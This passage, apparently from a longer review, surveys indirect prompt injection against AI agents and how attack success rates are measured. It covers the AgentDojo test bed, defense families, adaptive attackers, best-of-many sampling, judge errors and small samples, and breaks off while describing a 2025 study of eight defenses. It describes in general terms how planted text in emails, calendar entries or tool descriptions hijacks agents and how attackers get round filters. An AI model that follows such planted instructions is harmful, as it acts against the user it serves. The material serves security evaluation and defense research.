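# Adaptive attacks on AI agents and the measurement of attack success

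## Agents, prompt injection and attackers who adapt

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a file store or a web browser, and reading what they return. Anyone can send the user an email, post a hotel review or publish a web page, and if the text contains instructions, the agent may carry them out. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a third party plants instructions in content that an agent will read, to make it act against its user's wishes.

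Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, and they usually evaluate them by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An ASR means little without a description of the attacker. Many tests use a fixed attack text written before the defense existed. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense, so a defense that stops every fixed text may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

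### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the typical agent as a loop. The loop starts with a system prompt, in which the developer defines the agent's role, and a request from the user. Some agents also fetch background documents from a database, and some write out their reasoning before they act. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and specifies its settings, such as a calendar search for 26 May. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to everything the model has read so far. The model rereads all of this and chooses its next call, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or meets a stopping condition.

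Adding tool results to the conversation creates the weakness. Before the model reads a conversation, the software turns it into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Special markers show where the system prompt, the user's request and each tool result begin. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers tell the parts apart. The model processes the developer's instructions and a stranger's email through the same mechanism. Developers can train a model to give weight to the markers, but this only makes it more likely to treat the parts differently and doesn't guarantee that it will.

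Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can persuade to use its privileges for them. He thinks there is a good chance that developers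 will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and that designers should limit the damage a confused model can do.

Another difficulty is that agents often have to act on what they read. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent must get the amount and the payee from that file. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and complain that most benchmarks leave them out. A defense that made the agent ignore everything in its files would look very safe on those benchmarks, even though the agent could no longer do tasks like paying the bill.

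### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. The harm falls mostly on the public. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who may never have access to the user's agent, and the user is usually the victim. The harm can be a leaked file, a stolen payment or an email the user never meant to send.

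Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They showed that text on a web page could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when a user's query led the assistant to that page. Direct prompt injection, the older kind, in which a user's input overrides the developer's instructions, is closer to jailbreaking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) as indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

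Measuring the success of a jailbreak takes judgment about whether the answer is harmful enough to count, while a program can check whether a prompt injection made an agent send a certain email. A jailbreaker also sees every reply and can try again at once. Somebody who plants text in a hotel review has to wait for an agent to read it, and may find out only about the attempts that worked, for example because money arrives.

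### AgentDojo, the standard test bed

Much of the evidence on agents comes from one piece of test software, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces filled with invented emails, bank transactions, messages and bookings. Each workplace has a set of user tasks, which an ordinary user might ask for, and a set of injection tasks, which an attacker might want done. The software pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, and each pair is one security case.

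| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One harmless case from AgentDojo's Workspace set shows how the scoring works. The user asks who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May. The injection task is to send a short greeting to a particular outside address. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that each user task requires, so the tester can choose a place where the agent should look. Here, the tester plants an attack text in the event's calendar entry before the run. The agent searches the calendar and retrieves the entry, including the planted text. It might then name the guests, send the greeting,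 do both, or stop without doing either.

Two short programs then score the run. The utility check compares the agent's answer and the changes to the workspace with what the user asked for. The security check tests whether the attacker got the intended result, here an email sent with the right recipient and content. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed programs instead of a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

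Over *N* security cases, write *s* = 1 for a case in which the attacker's goal came about, and *u* = 1 for a case in which the agent did the user's task with no side effects from the attack. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i \qquad\qquad \text{utility under attack}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i$$

An agent that names the guests and sends nothing scores *u* = 1 and *s* = 0. If it sends the greeting, it scores *s* = 1 and, by this definition, *u* = 0, even if it also names the guests. If it stops before doing either, it scores 0 on both. A third measure, benign utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

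The ASR is easier to interpret alongside benign utility and utility under attack. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a benign utility of 69%, which fell to 50% under attack, and the attacker succeeded in 47.7% of cases (300 of 629). Command R+, a weaker model from Cohere, had an ASR below 1% but completed only a quarter of the user tasks. Its low ASR does not show that its design is safer because, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions.

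Those models are long out of date, but the test bed is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four workplaces. Hofer and colleagues count more than 900 pairs in the version they used. AgentDojo's designers meant it as a framework for others to extend with new attacks, and warned against treating it as a fixed test. Many later papers have nonetheless reported results on the attack texts that came with it.

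### The families of defense

Defenses differ mainly in where they act in the agent's loop. Prompt-level defenses leave the untrusted text in place and change the wording around it to help the model tell instructions from data. For instance, spotlighting puts marks around tool results, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after them.

Training-based defenses fine-tune the model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore instructions in tool results, or to give them lower priority than instructions from the developer and the user.

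A filter is a separate classifier or model that blocks or removes anything the agent would read that looks like an injection. It needs no change to the agent, but a filter strict enough to catch subtle attacks will also block harmless text.

Secret checks rely on information the attacker supposedly does not know. DataSentinel, a well-known example, gives a detector model the untrusted text and an instruction to repeat a secret string. If the model fails to repeat the string, DataSentinel treats this as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text instead.

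System-level defenses limit what the agent may do, regardless of what it has read. *PVDetector* (2026) lists privilege control, isolated execution and rules on where information may flow. These defenses do not have to recognize an injection, but they need a clear account of what the user wants, and users often leave out details.

Papers classify defenses differently. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three families, and groups some trained models with the prompt-level defenses and others with the system-level ones. Wang and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act on the text, the model or the execution of tool calls. Readers who see a claim that "system-level defenses" did well therefore need to check which defenses the paper counts as system-level.

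The first AgentDojo paper tested four simple defenses on GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after each tool call cut the ASR to 27.8% and raised benign utility to 85.5%, presumably because the reminder kept the agent on its task. A filter raised so many false alarms that utility dropped sharply. The best result, an ASR of 7.5%, came from a system-level rule that makes the model pick the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data and blocks all others. The rule works when the user's task only involves reading data and the attacker needs to send something, but it cannot help in the 17% of cases where the user's task already requires the tools the attacker needs. All of these figures come from a fixed attack text, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that repeating the request would work against an attacker who planned for it.

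### What the attacker knows and can see

A static attack is a text written before the defense under test and not changed in response to it. Static tests are popular because they take few resources and are easy to repeat, but Ma and colleagues point out that a defense can score well on them by reacting to surface features of the familiar texts. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 used automated search to find attacks, yet defenses and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

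To support a more general conclusion, a test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in their guide to testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. At the second level, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text. Ma and colleagues restrict their attacker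 further, letting it see only how many times an injection succeeded.

An attacker may have the weights of an openly published model but not know the defense, such as which filter a company has put in front of it. Knowledge of the user is separate from both. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the user's exact request from one who must write a single text that works across many requests. Someone planting text in a hotel review is normally in the second position.

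The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. For Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers change their strategy to counter a particular defense's design, and spend considerable resources doing so. For Ma and colleagues, the attacker knows roughly what kinds of defense exist but not which one is running, and improves the attack by trying versions and keeping what works. An attacker can be adaptive in only the first sense, by studying a filter's source code and writing a single text to get past it, or in only the second, by using a program that rewrites its text fifty times against an unknown defense. The strongest tests use both knowledge of the defense's design and feedback from repeated attempts.

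If a defense fails against an attacker who works only from feedback, it has failed under modest assumptions, since knowing the design would only have made the attack easier. A defense that withstands this attacker may still fail against one who has read the paper describing it. Some authors use "adaptive" even more loosely. Debenedetti and colleagues apply it to an attacker who picks the best of four ready-made texts for each case.

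### Kerckhoffs's principle and the image classifiers

The case for assuming a well-informed attacker predates machine learning. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern version of this principle is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public, because a key is smaller and easier to replace than a whole design.

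Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They write that a defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. This test is useful for secret checks. A new random string for each check would probably pass, but a fixed prompt that appears in a published paper would fail because anyone can read it.

Carlini and colleagues wrote after several years in which defenses for image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, had fared poorly. Attackers could fool these programs with adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The standard attack used the gradient to find which small changes would most increase the classifier's error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times.

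Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier and defeated all of them. They tested attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew the method but not the trained detector, and attackers who knew everything. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm directly against the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, and the average alteration grew by only about 10%.

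A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading conference whose developers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. Standard attacks failed against them, which made them look robust. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the missing gradient, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One defense that trained the classifier on freshly generated attacks was as robust as its developers had claimed. Athalye and colleagues observe that the burden of proof is heavier for a defender, who has to show that no attack works, than for an attacker, who needs only one that does.

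Researchers took the criticism seriously, and by 2020 nearly every new defense paper included an adaptive attack, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defenses they examined, without needing new techniques, even though the developers had tested almost all of them adaptively. Developers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense without asking how to change it for their own. After spending months on a defense, they also had little incentive to spend as long trying to break it.

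Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning to each defense. That conclusion is in tension with work on agents. Attacks on language models lack the efficient, reliable gradient methods that worked so well on images, and Nasr and colleagues relied partly on human attackers to break twelve language-model defenses in 2025. Ma and colleagues object that nobody can repeat or scale up a test that depends on people, so they built an automated attacker.

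## What an attack success rate measures

Tests with human attackers and tests with automated ones both produce an ASR, and readers compare the figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them, because the two figures measure different things or measure the same thing badly. For example, a defense with an ASR of 5% may not be safer than one with 20%. The paper is about jailbreaks, but most of its argument applies to agents too.

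### The quantity behind the figure

Chouldechova and colleagues start with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the trial to estimate the probability of survival in a wider population. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other would be unfair, however many patients took part.

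An ASR is also an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. The success criterion defines exactly which responses or actions count as a success. The distribution of goals specifies what attackers try to achieve and how often they pursue each goal. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, can access and can spend. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

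On this account, two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately. Running the same test on both models is not enough to ensure this. For example, if a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's contents, the benchmark no longer measures what it measured on the old model.

For agents, the goals are combinations of a user task and an injection task, and the choice of goals can change the measured ASR a great deal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested current models in AgentDojo with fixed attacker goals unrelated to the user's request and with goals close to what the user had asked for. At the first attempt, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 0.8% of cases with the fixed goals, 13.7% with nearby goals that would make the result incorrect, and 2.1% with nearby goals that would make it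 harmful. None of these is the model's true ASR, because each measures the success of a different attacker.

AgentDojo's injection tasks range from sending an ordinary email to passing on a security code, and take between one and twenty steps. Debenedetti and colleagues chose them by hand to cover a range of difficulty. The overall ASR gives every pair of tasks equal weight, though real attackers presumably have different priorities. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of jailbreak requests across risk areas, so a model may face much harder requests in one area than in another. A higher ASR in AgentDojo's banking set than in its travel set could likewise come from easier injection tasks.

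### One response against the best of 392

Their main example of a bad comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which proposed a jailbreak that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta, the jailbreak had an ASR of 0.89, against 0.31 for a well-known method that uses the model's gradients. Huang and colleagues concluded that their jailbreak was more effective.

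The testers measured the two success rates differently. For the gradient method, they generated one response to each request and judged it. For the new method, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. So 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while 0.89 estimates, roughly, how often at least one of 392 does. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. We therefore can't tell from these two figures whether the new method is better.

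Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed at around 0.2 under nearly all settings, while the share of requests with at least one success rose steeply as the settings became more random. Most of the gain came from trying many times and counting the best result, although Huang and colleagues had presented certain settings as making the model more vulnerable.

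A simple baseline for any method that gets several tries is to send the plain request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak. The ASR was 0.83. In that comparison, the best method had scored 0.88 on this model and most had scored below 0.6, but with a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

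The experiment shows how much repetition can raise an ASR, but the 0.83 doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help with 83% of dangerous requests. In the same paper, Chouldechova and colleagues criticize the 160 requests, many of which are harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable.

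Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using 50 requests, most of them more clearly harmful. With one response per request, the same Llama model produced no successes. With 100 per request, a model judge using a fairly strict standard found at least one success for half the requests, while one of the researchers, checking informally, put the figure at about 42%.

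Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the budget can reverse a ranking. On another open model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and one that places it in a fictional scenario scored 32%. They then cut the rewriting attack from 25 responses per request to five and raised the fictional-scenario attack from one to five. The rewriting attack's score fell to 16%, and the other's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

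### Repeated attempts and unequal tasks

The effect of repetition follows from a short calculation. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

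With *p* = 0.05, the formula gives 5% for one attempt and 40% for ten. It does not generally apply to a published ASR, which is an average over tasks that differ in how vulnerable they are. The table shows three imaginary sets of 100 tasks, each with an ASR of 5% at one attempt.

| Success probability of each task | ASR at 1 attempt | ASR at 10 attempts | ASR at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for all 100 tasks | 5% | 40% | 99% |
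| 0.10 for 50 tasks, 0 for 50 | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 for 5 tasks, 0 for 95 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the first set, the agent has a small weakness everywhere, and a persistent attacker will eventually succeed at almost any task. In the last, the agent has five fatal weaknesses and no others, so persistence gains nothing. A single-attempt test can't tell these apart, although they call for different repairs. The correct calculation applies the formula to each task separately and then averages:

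$$\text{ASR at } k \text{ attempts}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For a given single-attempt attack success rate (ASR), the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks, is highest when all tasks are equally vulnerable. Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average single-attempt ASR, p, therefore gives an upper limit, and p itself is the lower limit. A single-attempt ASR of 5% could mean an ASR anywhere from 5% to 40% over ten attempts.

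*On Task, Off Track* shows the difference on real agents. When the attacker wanted an incorrect result close to the user's request, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had nearly the same ASR in AgentDojo at one attempt, 13.7% and 13.1%. At three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's rose to 32.4% and GLM-5.3's to 27.6%, while the simple formula predicts about 36% and 34%. GLM-5.3's ASR probably rose less because its failures were more concentrated in particular cases, though chance may account for some of the difference.

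Neither limit holds for an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Revising the attack after each failure raises *p*, so the ASR at *k* attempts can exceed what the formula, which assumes no adaptation, predicts from the first try.

Testers also need to decide what counts as an attempt. If someone plants text on a web page and a thousand users' agents visit it, the attacker gets a thousand attempts without doing anything more. If each visit succeeded independently with a probability of 0.5%, the attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding against at least one user. Each user's risk would still be 0.5%, but a company that runs the agent for all thousand users needs the 99% figure. The US government's CAISI has repeated attacks in its tests of agents because a single run can miss an attack that works only some of the time.

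### Judges that make mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the tester can recognize a success, which is often the weakest part of the measurement in jailbreak research. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with three judges. The crudest counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. By that standard, translating requests into less widely spoken languages was the best of eight attacks, with a success rate of 96.0%. Under a model judge that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing, the same attack was the worst, at 2.7%. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the three target models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

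Part of this gap is a difference in definition, since refusing and failing to help are separate things. Even with an agreed definition, a judge will make errors of two kinds. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also counts as successes. The ASR it reports will on average be

$$\text{measured ASR}=\text{TPR}\times\text{true rate}+\text{FPR}\times(1-\text{true rate})$$

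Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. In their example, attacks succeed against both systems exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The judge misses more successes on the first system and wrongly flags more failures as successes on the second, a difference that its overall accuracy hides. Working backwards from these figures, it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

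They also cite cases where something like this seems to have happened. Researchers testing Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a harmful one, and that this was rare with other models. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared more vulnerable than Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge (40% to 24%) but less vulnerable under a model judge (36% to 64%).

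False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare, which is the situation a good defense is meant to produce. Take a defense with a true rate of 1% and a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. The measured ASR is

$$0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.99=0.0095+0.0495=0.059$$

The measured ASR is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and about 84% of the successes counted are mistakes. If the developers then eliminated the weakness, the measured ASR would only drop to 5%, and a tester would need a large sample to notice the improvement.

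Repeated attempts compound this error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks as successful, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 failed attacks about 39.5% of the time. A tester who makes 50 attempts per goal and counts the goal as met if any attempt is flagged would then report an ASR of about 39.5% against a system that resisted every attack. Nguyen and colleagues invented the error rates in this example, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labelers found only 1,437 of 6,642 judge-flagged responses to be harmful, which is a reason to take the problem seriously.

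If the error rates are known, the tester can solve the formula for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the example, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 1%. The tester has to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and small mistakes in those estimates have large effects. If the tester believed the FPR was 4% when it was really 5%, the corrected rate would be about 2.1%, about twice the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. The error rates must also come from responses like those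 in the test, because a judge that does well on ordinary harmful text may do badly on the odd text that some attacks produce.

A judge that misses most failures creates the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that model judges checking the quality of agents that handled customers' transactions caught about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found. A rate of 0% from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the conversations.

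### Checking what an agent did

Part of this is easier with agents, because a program can often check the state of the workplace after a run. Wang and colleagues found that four of five prompt injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo, rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks like this.

A program can still check the wrong thing, and the judge-error formula then applies to it too. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, for any purpose. Many of the user's tasks needed the same tools, so an agent that ignored the injection and ran the database query its user had asked for counted as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The ASR was 21.7% when only the tool name had to match the attacker's goal, and 1.2% when the settings of the tool call also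 had to match. In the formula, the first check had an FPR of about 21%.

A more basic fault in the same benchmark was that its software recognized only four descriptions of where to put the attack text, and silently left the text out if a test case used any other wording. As a result, 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the benchmark still counted them as trials. One small open model had an ASR of 62.8% under the old software. In Shaw's corrected version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and followed it in none. The corrected test used different environments and only static attacks, so this result does not mean the model is safe. Shaw audited only one benchmark, and it is unclear how common these faults are in others.

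Very strict checks err in the other direction, by missing attacks that partly succeed. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants copies of all the user's unread emails. AgentDojo's check requires the complete set to reach the right address, so an agent that leaks all but one of the emails counts as having resisted the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) addresses this by reporting a strict rate, which counts only attempts where the agent completes the attacker's goal correctly, and a relaxed rate, which also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete details.

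This matters more when agents often comply partway. The *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) had two judges score 14,560 runs of an agent. They nearly agreed on full successes, at 5.6% and 5.3% of runs, but the first judge found partial compliance in 2.0% and the second in 7.3%. Counting both categories gives 7.6% and 12.6%. Partial compliance seems to have been more open to interpretation than full success.

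A low ASR can have nothing to do with security, as with the weak models in the first AgentDojo tests. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero with its default instructions. The researchers saw in the records that it often put off payments when details were missing, so they told it to act without asking for clarification and tested it again. Shaw found a model that failed all ten trivial tool-use tasks in a set, and called its security unmeasurable. AgentDojo partly guards against mistaking a low ASR for security. Hofer and colleagues note that it can give the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request, which shows whether the agent can do the task at all.

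Utility figures can mislead too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found AgentDojo cases in which the attack text replaces information the user's task requires. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has overwritten the bill. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack, so the measured utility under attack is too low.

Testers also use different denominators. *On Task, Off Track* divides by only the cases in which the agent reached the planted text, while AgentDojo's ASR divides by all cases. If an agent reads the text in half its runs and obeys it in a tenth of those, the first method gives 10% and the second 5%. The 10% figure is more useful for judging the model's resistance, and the 5% figure for judging the risk of the whole task.

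### Too few trials

Even if every attack is judged correctly, the measured success rate has sampling error. Suppose a defense stops all 100 attacks in a test. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of no successes in 100 independent trials would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or just under 5%. A result of zero therefore rules out rates much above 3% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 2%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* trials without a success is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

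Agent tests are often much smaller. Shaw ran 43 attacks against a version of GPT-5.6. One succeeded when the agent had no defense, and none did when a defense limited its tools. The 95% interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 12.1% without the defense and 0% to 8.2% with it (the method differs slightly from the rule of thumb). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the test can't show that the defense helped. Shaw calculated that a test needs 62 attacks for each defense to reliably detect even a drop from 60% to 35%.

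The number of cases can also overstate how much evidence there is. The 240 security cases in AgentDojo's Workspace set come from only six injection tasks. An agent that is resistant to one of these tasks will probably resist it in most of the 40 cases that use it. The results are therefore not independent, and the uncertainty is larger than the usual formula for 240 trials gives.

The upper limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. The calculation treats each trial as a random draw from a population of attacks, so a hundred failures by one fixed text are evidence only about that text. They put no limit on how often a different text would succeed, and an adaptive attacker will look for a different text because the first one failed. More trials of the same attack narrow the interval but don't make it more relevant to that attacker.

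### The average attack and the worst one

A tester can also summarize several attacks with one ASR in at least three ways: average the ASRs of all the attacks, report the ASR of the single most successful attack, or count a goal as met if any of the attacks achieves it. The third method gives the highest figure.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) calculated all three for two families of jailbreak on small open models. One family uses a second model to rewrite the request, and the other encodes the request. The paper tested nine versions of the first and 36 of the second, all on the same 100 harmful requests.

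| Jailbreak family and target model | Average version | Best version | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A paper could honestly report an ASR of 16%, 81% or 100% for the encoding attack on Mistral-7B. Maple and colleagues conclude that papers should publish all three, since most report only a figure close to the best version's. They think the gap between 81% and 100% suggests that different versions succeed on different requests. That probably explains part of the gap, but trying 36 versions also means making 36 attempts. If the model's responses vary between runs, running the best version 36 times would also have raised the ASR, but the study did not include that baseline. The best version's ASR may also be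 slightly too high, because Maple and colleagues chose that version using the same requests on which they report its score.

The figure a defender needs depends on the attacker. The average describes an attacker who picks a version at random, which few serious attackers would do. An attacker who can test versions on a copy of the agent before planting one text will do about as well as the best version. One who can keep trying until something works will get closer to the third figure. Debenedetti and colleagues offer a measure of this third kind, which credits the best of several ready-made texts in each case.

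The attacker may also be able to choose where to put the text. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* placed identical attack texts either in a tool's results or in its description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool. Gemini 3 Flash had an average ASR of 8.8% with the text in the results and 74.6% with it in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, the model with the lower ASR in one placement had the higher ASR in the other.

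For most models, the usual test of tool results gave a rate close to the worse of the two. The gap was 1.4 percentage points or less for half of the models, and two models account for much of the average gap of 9.1 points. The tool description matters only if the attacker controls a tool that the agent has installed, which is harder than sending an email. If all of an agent's tools come from a trusted supplier, the usual test may be the right one.

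The highest success rate among the attacks a tester tried is a lower limit on the worst case, because an untried attack may do better. Confidence intervals describe only how precisely the test measured the attacks it included, so they don't account for untried attacks, which are often a defender's main worry.

### Finding flaws without measuring them

Some red teamers would reply that their job is to find flaws so that developers can fix them, not to measure anything. Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and say that red teaming often works as an "existence proof" that shows a failure is possible and sometimes reveals a kind of failure nobody had thought of. Their criticism applies when people turn the results into rates and compare them.

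This matters for work on adaptive attacks, which often tests the claim that a defense stops nearly all attacks. A few confirmed successes on very different tasks can seriously weaken that claim, and it matters little whether the attacker needed ten attempts or a thousand, unless the developers claimed only that the defense would withstand a limited number of attempts. A claim that one defense is twice as secure as another is much harder to support. Researchers have to test both defenses with the same goals and budget, use attacks that suit each equally well, and use a judge that makes similar errors on both.

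Large searches for flaws often produce a success rate as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 8,648 of more than 271,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but that figure depends on how many failed drafts people submitted before each success. The successful attacks are useful to developers however many attempts failed. A red team that finds nothing has a harder time interpreting its result, and needs to record which goals it tried, how many attempts it made and how much it knew about the defense.

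## Experiments that fit the attack to a named defense

Two studies from 2025 tested how much an attacker gains by adapting to a particular defense. Each study took published defenses, designed or chose an attack for each one, and measured the attack success rate again. Many of these defenses had looked strong against fixed attacks.

### Eight defenses on two small agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against an attacker with white-box access to the agent's model, any filter and all the prompts. Three defenses screened tool results: a classifier trained to recognize injections, a language model asked whether the text contained an injection, and a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as gibberish. Four changed what the agent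 read, by warning it about injections, putting marks around tool results, repeating the user's request after the tool results, or paraphrasing the tool results. The last fine-tuned the agent's model on cases in which it had resisted an attack.

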